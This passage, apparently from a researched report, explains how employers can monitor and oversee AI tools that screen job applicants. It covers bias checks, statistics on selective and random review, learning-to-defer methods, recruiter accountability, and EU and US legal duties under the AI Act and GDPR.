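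A gap between groups should prompt an investigation. The analyst can check whether a stated requirement accounts for the gap and whether the job needs that requirement. The analyst can also submit many pairs of CVs that differ only in details that signal the group, such as the name. If the scores differ consistently, differences in qualifications can't be the reason. Even if they don't, the tool may still be using something that correlates with group membership, such as a break in employment.

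None of these studies tested whether monitoring makes hiring fairer. The case for monitoring is that these patterns are visible only in combined data, and that participants in Wilson's and Gaudeul's studies did not reliably correct them. Some laws require bias audits, but an employer has reason to monitor even where the law doesn't require an audit, because an audit of the tool alone would miss the second employer's problem.

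### Missing data, privacy and small groups

An employer can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. In 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. The researchers later had to infer many users' gender from their first names, and it remained unknown for 23% of CVs. Their method was over 99% accurate on the names it could classify, but names are a much less reliable guide to ethnicity and are almost no help in identifying disability. It is better to ask applicants directly, store the answers separately from their applications, and give only the analyst access, so that recruiters don't see the information but the employer can still monitor for bias.

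In the EU, employers need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), to process sensitive data like ethnicity or health. Some applicants will refuse, perhaps because they fear discrimination, so the rates at which the tool advances those who answer may not represent everyone. The analyst should report how many people did not answer and how often the tool advanced them. Reporting on groups of only a few people also requires care because it could reveal how an individual answered.

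A real bias can also easily go undetected when a group is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 30% and 20%, an employer needs about 290 applicants in each group. A vacancy with 600 applicants is large enough if the groups are equal in size. If only 60 of the 600 belong to group B, the same rates give a z of about 1.6, which is weak evidence. At the interview stage, with eight candidates, the employer can learn almost nothing from the comparison. A z below 2 therefore does not show that the tool is fair.

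Combining vacancies can create a gap between groups where none exists within any job. Suppose one job advances 40% of its applicants and another advances 10%, with no difference between groups in either. If two thirds of group A apply for the first job and two thirds of group B apply for the second, the combined figures are 150 out of 500 for group A and 100 out of 500 for group B, as in the opening example. Combining can also hide a gap when group A advances at a higher rate in one job and group B does in another. The analyst should compare groups within each job, or within sets of similar jobs, before combining the differences.

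Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An analyst who makes 20 comparisons a month at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent gap a month even if the tool and recruiters treat everyone alike. Analysts can limit these false alarms by choosing the main comparisons in advance and checking whether a gap persists in the next batch of applicants.

Small numbers make it especially hard to judge individual recruiters. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance from job to job. Recruiters may have behaved alike, but with about 23 contacts per job, chance would produce much of the variation anyway. Employers should look first at the tool and the process as a whole, and at individual recruiters only after each has made enough decisions.

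Monitoring also doesn't identify which applicants were wrongly rejected. If groups A and B were equally qualified and the tool should have advanced 30% of each, about 50 of group B's 400 rejected applicants should have been interviewed. Someone still has to read the rejected files to find them.

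## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Reading all 890 rejected files in the example of 1,000 applicants would take about 74 hours, and the AI was right about nearly all of them. Under selective review, an employer sends only some cases to a person and follows the AI's recommendation in the rest. The employer can choose which cases to send by how uncertain the AI is, by how much harm a mistake would do, or at random.

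Choosing by uncertainty and cost takes five steps for each applicant:

1. The system scores the applicant and proposes a decision.
2. It estimates the chance that this decision is wrong (e_AI).
3. It estimates the chance that a recruiter would get the same case wrong (e_R).
4. It multiplies the difference by the cost of a mistake (L) and compares the result with the cost of the recruiter's time (k).
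5. It sends the case to the recruiter if (e_AI − e_R) × L > k. Otherwise the recommendation stands.

Suppose the AI has a 45% chance of being wrong about an applicant and the recruiter has a 28% chance. If a mistake is as bad as losing an hour of work, having the recruiter review the case saves the equivalent of about ten minutes on average, so a five-minute review is worth doing.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a wrongful rejection does. Take a recruiter who overrides 40% of faulty rejections and 5% of sound ones, needs five minutes per file, and loses an hour to each unnecessary interview. If a wrongful rejection is as bad as losing one hour, reading a rejected file is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above about 30%. If it is as bad as losing ten hours, the threshold drops to about 3%. The average rejection in the example has a 2.2% chance of being wrong,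 so the recruiter should still read only those above the 3% threshold.

If the AI doesn't give calibrated estimates of its chance of error, an employer can check how much an applicant's result depends on arbitrary choices, such as which model it uses. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) replaces each applicant's single rank with a set of plausible ranks, which shows the recruiter whose position is uncertain. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, found that two models with similar overall performance put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Applicants whose result depends on the model are good choices for review, though comparing models won't reveal mistakes that both make.

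### A thousand cases and two hundred reviews

Suppose an AI is 85% accurate, so it makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases. It marks 200 of them as uncertain, and these 200 cases include 90 of the errors. The table shows what happens if a recruiter decides some of the cases instead of the AI.

| Who decides | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 150 | 85.0% |
| Recruiter, 72% accurate, decides the 200 uncertain cases | 60 + 56 = 116 | 88.4% |
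| Recruiter, 55% accurate on hard cases, decides the same 200 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 85.0% |
| Recruiter, 72% accurate, decides 200 random cases | 120 + 56 = 176 | 82.4% |
| Recruiter, 72% accurate, decides everything | 280 | 72.0% |

A recruiter who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result by reviewing the cases the AI marks uncertain, because the AI is right on only 55% of them. The same amount of work on randomly chosen cases would make the result worse.

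The other 60 errors, 40% of the total, are in the 800 cases the AI was confident about, which nobody reviews. Giving the recruiter more time wouldn't help much, because the AI is 92.5% accurate on those cases and a recruiter who is 72% accurate would add more errors than they removed.

The gain also disappears if the recruiter is only 55% accurate on the uncertain cases. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were 72% accurate without AI, but they were reviewing ordinary files, and cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. An employer should therefore measure its recruiters' accuracy on the uncertain cases before relying on this arrangement.

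### Learning to defer

Sending the recruiter every case in which the AI's confidence falls below a set level doesn't account for which candidates the recruiter judges well. Suppose the AI is 60% sure about a nurse and 60% sure about an engineer, and the recruiter is right about 80% of nurses but only half of engineers. Only the nurse's file should go to the recruiter. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system to make this distinction using records of its own errors and the human's.

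Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to classifiers from 1957 that could decline to answer. Modern versions have a classifier h, which predicts the answer, and a rejector r, which equals 1 when the system hands case x to the human and 0 when it keeps it. Training aims to minimise the expected value of:

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) is wrong] + r(x) × [the human is wrong]

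Each bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule sends a case to the human whenever the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

Most such systems assume that the human's accuracy stays constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system also uses the expert's recent record, and decides more cases itself when the expert is likely to be doing badly. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer at classifying photographs and abusive posts. The experts were simulated, but replaying real people's answers to the photographs gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. A system that rarely hands over cases can't detect when the expert's accuracy recovers.

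Each case sent to a tired reviewer may also make the next review worse. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases a simulated reviewer has handled and plans the remaining ones within a fixed workload. On four sets of images, it beat methods that ignored fatigue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with reviewers who have a backlog. Its method uses their delayed answers to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of stated confidence.

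None of these systems was tested on hiring, where the training data are the main obstacle. The system needs cases with known right answers to learn when recruiters are wrong, and employers have none for rejected applicants. If a developer used recruiters' decisions as the right answers, the recruiters would never appear to be wrong, and the best rule would be to send them every case. Fictitious applicants could supply some of the missing answers.

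### Deferral in job interviews

The closest test in hiring is *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), which compared ways for a language model to assess interview answers or defer to a person. The simplest method scored each criterion from 1 to 4, then advanced answers that averaged at least 3, rejected those that averaged 1.5 or less and deferred the rest. In another, the model looked for evidence in the answer for or against each skill. A stricter version also checked that quotations appeared in the answer, and deferred unless three wordings of the same answer all got the same decision.

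| Method | Share of 216 answers decided | Disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence for each skill | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Evidence, quotations and consistent wording | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

Using the evidence method instead of the scores produced 46 more decisions and six more disagreements with the reference, or about one disagreement for every eight extra decisions. The wording check deferred 11 decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. It did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it deferred had disagreed. Inconsistency can therefore be a useful warning, but relying on it also sends people many cases the AI got right. Because the answers were synthetic and an AI helped prepare the reference judgments, the figures are a better guide to this trade-off than to accuracy with real applicants.

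Reviewing uncertain cases can increase the total number of CVs a person has to read. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a CV sorter they had built for academic vacancies. It suggests a reading order, learns from the committee's judgments and rejects nobody. In simulations with 300 synthetic CVs, the committee judged 120 to train the tool, then read the rest in its suggested order until it had found 95% of the relevant applicants. When the tool chose the 120 at random, the committee read 69% of the CVs in total. When it chose the 120 it was most uncertain about, the committee read 82%, because most of those CVs were irrelevant and the strong applicants still had to be read. The deployed tool now suggests CVs from across the range of scores.

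### How selection changes the reviewer's task

Selective review also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for deferring cases to a person, using chest X-rays in which one condition was rare. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38 to 48% of those showing the condition. In hiring, suitable applicants are usually the rare group, so they might be unusually common among the uncertain files.

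The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies. When 90% of the images were smooth, accuracy on the smooth ones fell to 62%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were the majority. This reverses the usual finding that people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. An employer could tell recruiters roughly what mix to expect, although the study did not test this.

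Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that models are often less certain about under-represented groups. A threshold for withholding uncertain advice can therefore leave applicants from these groups with slower decisions by unaided humans while others get AI-assisted ones, even if the same threshold applies to everyone. The researchers prefer, for legal reasons, to show uncertain advice with a warning rather than withhold it, but they acknowledge that the warning may not improve decisions. Cecil's results suggest that very uncertain advice can do more harm than good, so recruiters could record their own judgment before seeing it. The group-level analyst should also check whether some groups are sent to review more often than others.

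The system can sometimes ask a person for missing information instead of handing over the whole case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which combining an expert's answer with the model's output works better than leaving the decision to the expert. For the backend engineer, the system could ask whether designing PostgreSQL tables counts as SQL experience, which a recruiter could answer in seconds.

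### Random checks of rejected applicants

Only a check that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence can reveal its confident errors. If 20 of 890 rejections are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n files contains at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − 20/890)^n

The chance that the sample contains at least one wrongful rejection reaches 95% at 132 files, or 123 by an exact calculation that accounts for drawing each file only once. Reading 132 files takes 11 hours. A sample of that size would contain about three wrongful rejections on average. If the reviewer recognises only 40% of the wrongful rejections they read, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 70%.

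The sample is better for monitoring the tool than for correcting individual rejections, since it would miss about 17 of the 20 wrongly rejected people. It also gives only a rough error rate. If a reviewer found three wrongful rejections among 132 files, the number among all 890 could be from about five to more than fifty. An employer can spread the sample over several vacancies for similar jobs, as long as the tool and its settings stay the same.

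Random checks need fewer files to find an error when errors are more common. In the example with 60 errors among 800 confident cases, a random sample of 40 would contain about three errors on average and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. An employer with time for 200 reviews might use 160 for uncertain cases and 40 for randomly chosen confident ones. Those 40 should be used to measure the AI's accuracy on confident cases, and a recruiter should overturn its decision only on clear evidence, such as a required skill that the AI missed.

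### Whether a second reviewer helps

In a blind second review, another person judges the applicant without seeing the AI's advice or the first recruiter's decision. The effect depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and each recruiter independently overrides 40% of faulty advice and 5% of sound advice.

| Rule | Errors fixed | New errors |
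|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 20 | 48 |
| Two recruiters, either can override | 32 | 93 |
| Two recruiters, both must agree to override | 8 | 2 |

If either of two recruiters can override the AI, they catch more errors than one recruiter would, but they also overturn more correct recommendations. Requiring both to agree on an override catches fewer errors, but it is the only one of the three rules that improves accuracy here. Real recruiters' judgments aren't independent, as the correlated scores in the Monash experiment showed, so both two-person rules would give results closer to those of one recruiter.

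No published study seems to have compared one reviewer with two in AI-assisted hiring. The closest evidence comes from Epping's cell images, where majority voting led to more missed cancers when cancers were rare. Two people may also each expect the other to do the checking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) noticed this risk when they wrote down the duties of two overseers for a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

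Having a second recruiter read all 890 rejected applications would also take a lot of time (another 74 hours). If either recruiter could override a rejection, the two would rescue about five more suitable people than one recruiter would, but add about 41 unnecessary interviews. Even if a wrongful rejection is as bad as ten unnecessary interviews, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about seven such interviews. Second reviews make more sense for a random sample, for finalists, and for cases where the first recruiter and the AI disagree.

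### Running recruiters and AI in parallel

In a parallel run, recruiters select applicants without the AI tool while it assesses the same pool. West Monroe used this method to find candidates its sourcing tool had missed, and IT Brew reports that the firm repeats similar tests twice a year. Disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, so the employer should interview some applicants whom only the recruiters chose and some whom only the AI chose. The interviewers shouldn't know who chose each applicant.

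Zhao and Wei recommend comparing recruiters alone, recruiters with AI advice, and a selective system that sends some cases to people. An employer could randomly assign applicants to the three arrangements, then compare how many finalists from each pass the same final interview and how many hours each takes.

In the two experiments in *Better Together*, finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. To detect a difference of that size, such as between pass rates of 40% and 60%, an employer needs about 95 finalists per arrangement. Comparing two arrangements would take about 24 vacancies in total, with eight finalists each. Detecting a five-point difference would take more than 1,500 finalists per arrangement, so a small employer can detect only a large improvement or a serious failure.

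### Who watches the system

Someone has to act on what these checks find. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: individual cases, the system as a whole, and compliance with rules. In their hiring example, an AI transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the rating.

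| Overseer | Task | Information | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Judge whether the rating is usable for each applicant | The recording, with warnings about audio quality and transcription errors | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Check that the system works properly across applicants | Dashboard of performance and fairness measures, with alerts | Warn the others; stop the rating tool |
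| Compliance officer | Decide whether reported problems are fairness problems | Reports from the other two | Warn the others; stop the tool; propose fixes |

This gives each person something they can realistically detect. A manager can hear that a recording is bad, but needs the technician's figures to learn that ratings have fallen for a whole group. In the example, however, each overseer decides whether to intervene, and although two people can stop the tool, neither is clearly required to. The example is also a filled-in template, and nobody has measured its effect on errors.

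An employer can close these gaps by naming one person who must stop the tool when a stated limit is reached, and a deputy to cover absences. The hiring manager should be able to pause automatic rejections for their own vacancy, since they may be the first to notice a problem. For CV screening, the manager would need to see the CV and the passage each claim is based on, instead of the audio warnings.

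### What to log

If an employer discovers a fault in June, it has to work out which applicants the fault affected in March. This can be difficult because several companies may supply parts of one system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that the software that extracts text from CVs, the ranking model and the cutoff can all change continuously, and that employers usually can't inspect the vendor's part. A text extractor that seems harmless alone may also cause discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cutoff.

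The log should therefore keep, for every applicant:

- the original CV and the text the software extracted from it
- the job criteria, the cutoff, and the version of each component
- the score, the stated confidence and the reasons or summary shown
- whether a person reviewed the case, and whether uncertainty, stakes or a random draw selected it
- the recruiter's first judgment, when they saw the advice, the final decision and the reason for any override

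Nobody should be able to alter entries afterwards, and staff should be able to rerun an old case. If the vendor has retired the old version, only the stored text and score may remain, so the contract should require notice before each update. Mou and colleagues warn that records of an expert's accuracy could be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to allocate cases.

### When to suspend the tool

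An employer should set the limits before the first results arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a bad one away. No study seems to have tested such limits in hiring, so these are starting points:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| After an update, test CVs fall on the other side of the cutoff | Stop automatic rejections until someone has explained the change |
| A random sample of 132 rejections contains seven or more wrongful ones | Stop automatic rejections for that type of job |
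| A missed qualification is missed again when staff resubmit the CV | Stop using that criterion and look for past cases |
| A gap between groups persists in the next batch, and job requirements don't explain it | Stop the tool for the affected jobs |
| Log entries are missing, or a component changed without notice | Stop automatic rejections until the record is complete |

The limit of seven errors suits a tool that normally gets 20 of 890 rejections wrong. At that rate, about 3% of samples would contain seven or more errors by chance. If the error rate tripled, about 80% of samples would reach the limit, provided the reviewers recognised the errors.

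If the employer suspends the tool completely, recruiters need 50 hours to read 600 applications at five minutes each. Stopping only the automatic rejections is often enough. Recruiters can still use the ranking as a reading order, as with Mohammadi's sorter, and add a random selection of low-ranked files. If the ranking is faulty, they need a different order, and the employer may have to extend the deadline.

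### Reconsidering past applicants

Fixing the tool does not help the people it has already rejected. Suppose staff discover that it misses SQL experience listed under product names such as PostgreSQL. They should use the log to find when the fault began and which vacancies used the faulty version, then search the stored CVs for those names. If 30 of the 450 people rejected for one vacancy match, reading their files takes 2.5 hours instead of 37.5 for all 450. Reading a random sample of the other files would show whether the search was too narrow.

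A recruiter who didn't make the original decision should read these files without seeing the old score. The corrected tool can help order the files, but it shouldn't decide alone, because its correction needs checking. If the vacancy is still open, applicants who should have advanced can rejoin at the stage they missed. If it has been filled, the employer can tell them what happened and offer an interview for the next similar job.

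Applicants can also find errors that the employer's searches miss. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring processes and found that they valued a right to appeal more than a bias audit. They valued the right to appeal about as much when the AI made more errors, so they seem to want it for more than correcting mistakes. For an appeal to help correct errors, the rejection has to give a reason specific enough to dispute. An applicant told "no evidence of SQL" can point to the PostgreSQL line on their résumé, and staff can then search for others with the same problem, including those who never appealed.

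## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what the law requires

Responsibility for a wrong rejection may be shared by the vendor that built the tool, the person at the company who set the cutoff, and a recruiter who may have approved the result in a few seconds. How an employer divides responsibility among them affects how carefully the recruiter checks later applications. The law also divides responsibility, and does so differently in Europe and the United States.

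### Answering for results or for the review

A recruiter under outcome accountability answers for how decisions turn out, such as how many new hires are still at the company after a year. Process accountability instead covers how the recruiter reached a decision, whether or not it turned out well.

An employer sees only some of the outcomes of its hiring decisions. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who reviewed the tool's rejections sent eight suitable people to interview, along with about 44 unsuitable ones. The interviewers will remember the 44, but if the recruiter had restored nobody, no one would have noticed the loss of the eight. A recruiter judged on the quality of interviewees therefore has reason to leave the tool's rejections alone, even if the employer would gladly accept 44 wasted interviews to find eight good candidates.

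Process accountability can cover rejected applicants, because an auditor can ask how the recruiter checked a file without knowing how the applicant would have done in the job. It also avoids the problem Yin and colleagues describe, in which keeping people vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a check takes effort the recruiter values at $1, and the employer audits one file in 20. A penalty of just over $20 for each unchecked approval found in an audit then makes checking worthwhile, whether the AI errs on a quarter of files or on one in a hundred. Over the same range, the bonus needed for correct decisions rose from $4 to $100. But the auditor must be able to tell a real check from a pretended one, and recruiters who learn what the auditor looks for may do only that.

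Accountability doesn't always make people think harder. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn before they start that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what answer their audience wants. People who do know tend to drift towards that answer. A recruiter whose director has just bought the tool can guess that the director would prefer them to follow its recommendations.

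In an early experiment on automation, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or follow a wrong instruction although more reliable instruments contradicted it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Following a wrong instruction is the closer match to a recruiter approving a faulty rejection with the CV on the screen. Skitka and colleagues found that people did this partly because they ignored the contrary information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

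An earlier study by the same group found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. The closest test in hiring is Kupfer's responsibility reminder, which did not significantly change how much people checked or whom they chose. The evidence that accountability reduces errors therefore comes mostly from flight simulators, where pilots can see a wrong reading on another instrument within seconds.

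### When an evaluator can see how often a worker follows the AI

Accountability can also make people override AI advice too often. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports an experiment with 450 American freelancers, hired through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist later rated them, and the ratings guided which 30% would be invited back at double pay.

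The specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy for one group, but for another group also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate the worker would be on the same AI-assisted task, so following good advice should not have counted against anyone.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
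| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to switch. Over 100 images, they switched about 4.3 fewer times and got 2.7 fewer images right, which implies that at least six in ten of the additional recommendations they declined were correct.

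A third group of workers knew that the specialist had been told of their strong record on the platform, but this didn't restore their reliance on the AI. Their fear had some basis, because when returning workers rated one another, with money at stake on their partner's accuracy, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Workers also seemed to worry that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. The share who asked for their public feedback to emphasise confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when that feedback was going to disclose their AI use.

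The experiment involved sorting images, not hiring, and visibility might have the opposite effect on recruiters in a company that wants staff to use its new tool. The paper also cites a study of judges who changed how they used algorithmic advice under greater public scrutiny, but the scrutiny increased near re-election, when other incentives changed too. An employer that shows managers how often each recruiter overrides the tool should expect recruiters to change their decisions to improve that number. It would do better to show how many faulty and sound recommendations each recruiter overrode on files with known answers, so that overriding too often looks as bad as overriding too little.

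### What a real power to override requires

Most hiring software has a button for changing the recommendation. Whether a recruiter can use it depends on four conditions.

The recruiter needs time. Someone with 600 applications to review in one eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. HR employees in Cecil's study spent about that long on each CV and, without advice, misjudged nearly a third of them.

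The recruiter needs the CV, the criteria and the evidence behind the score, because a score alone gives them no basis for disagreeing with it.

A recruiter's authority to overrule the tool has to cover the applicants it rejects as well as those it advances. Recruiters who must ask a director before restoring a rejected applicant have little of that authority.

Finally, the recruiter must be able to slow the process down without being penalized. If accepting advice takes one click but overriding it takes a three-minute form and a supervisor's signature, a recruiter with a mild doubt will accept. Asking for a short reason in both cases instead would remove that difference. A daily target for files also pushes recruiters to accept, because each check leaves less time to meet the target.

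Nobody seems to have varied these conditions one at a time in a hiring experiment, so we don't know which matters most. But if any of them is missing, the recruiter's signature is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the decision.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters may not notice that a condition is missing. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet many described basing those decisions on work done by AI, which wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and then summarised the applicants' answers.

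One recruiter said she didn't necessarily double-check whom her screening tool filtered out, because she trusted it. Another passed along the 15% of applicants that an AI agent approved for the interview stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". Her account suggests that being responsible for a decision can make a person feel in control of it, even if they aren't. A third recruiter pasted AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

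Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect". Counting overrides wouldn't reveal its influence. If the AI drafts a scoring guide that makes Java essential, a recruiter who applies the guide conscientiously will reject a developer who knows Rust and C++ but not Java, just as the tool does. The log will then appear to show a sound recommendation and a careful review.

Many of the recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. One said that using it more was a corporate goal for the following year, and that every department had to contribute. Others felt they had to keep up with faster colleagues or with applicants who used AI. Some had become suspicious of CVs that matched the advert too well and relied on gut instinct or "vibe checks", which can lead them to override the AI but is unlikely to help them tell faulty advice from sound advice.

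The researchers found most of these participants by contacting 560 people, and interviewed only those who already used generative AI. The interviews show how a recruiter can feel in charge while checking very little, but they do not show how common this is. The researchers also did not measure the recruiters' actual decisions.

### Who is responsible under each law

The main rules differ in what they ask of the reviewer and in who answers for a failure.

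| Rule | What it asks of the human reviewer | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias, be able to reverse its output | The vendor for the design; the employer for choosing and supporting the reviewer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence on the decision, or step in when the applicant asks | The employer; sometimes the company that produces the score |
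| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing | The employer |
| California civil rights rules | No set form of review | The employer, and a vendor acting as its agent |
| California privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, have authority to change the decision | The business using the tool |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Review an adverse decision on appeal, where technically feasible | The developer and the employer |

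None of these rules fines the individual recruiter. If the recruiter takes the blame, it will usually be through the employer's own discipline.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most tools that judge applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples, including software that ranks CVs, scores interview answers, searches for candidates online or targets job adverts at particular people. Its first example is a ranking tool whose recommendations recruiters are free to override. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

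McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's high-risk classification. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that the classification depends on how much the system actually influences the decision. The exemptions cover narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews, confirming a professional licence, or sorting the information in CVs into a searchable database, but they do not apply to tools that profile people.

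Article 14 concerns the design of the system. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the vendor, must supply a system that lets overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article names as automation bias
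- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't set a minimum share of faulty recommendations that recruiters must catch. A vendor could satisfy the second point with a written warning, although in Kupfer's experiment a warning did not clearly improve decisions. A further rule requires two people to confirm a result separately, but it applies to remote biometric identification and not to hiring.

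The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, tell applicants that it is using one, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Of the four conditions for a real override, the article names only authority. Time might count as "necessary support", but the article does not protect a recruiter who misses a target because they checked carefully.

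Recruiters who use a general-purpose chatbot to assess candidates may make their employer take on the vendor's legal duties. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain that a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's language model is responsible for the system's final compliance, even though it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. Employers that use the system may then find it hard to oversee at all.

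These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but days earlier the EU amended the Act to postpone them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so companies should not count on another delay.

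The Act covers a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an older tool without these protections. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe vendors continually updating their parsers, models and thresholds, so how often this happens will depend on which updates count as significant changes.

A vendor or employer that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% is for prohibited practices. These include inferring emotions in the workplace, which has been unlawful since February 2025 with limited exceptions. This ban is relevant to vendors of video interview software.

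Since the 2026 amendments, employers must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. Previously, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. The amendments also gave employers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Only providers of high-risk systems had this legal basis before. The change should make it easier to compare selection rates by group, although employers must still meet strict safeguards.

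### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

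In the vacancy with 600 applicants, the 450 automatic rejections are made without a person. The manager in the ICO's example, who glances at the red scores and rejects those candidates, is a harder case. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, a rejection made after a glance still falls under Article 22. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that also depend on whether a decision had meaningful human involvement.

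The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would not count as having made a decision, or from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

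The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores applicants for employers. Hiring vendors, however, often process the data on the employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible as the "controller". A vendor that builds its own profiles of people and sells scores to many employers looks more like SCHUFA.

The test is how people use the score in practice, so the override log could become evidence. An employer whose recruiters rejected 449 of 450 low scorers would struggle to argue that the score was only one factor. This gives employers an incentive to encourage overrides so that the process looks more human, but as the break-even ratio shows, most employers with an accurate tool would then make worse decisions. Reasons recorded for each candidate are better evidence of independent judgement than a high override rate.

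The EU may still change these rules. The package that included the AI Act amendments also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### New York, California and Colorado

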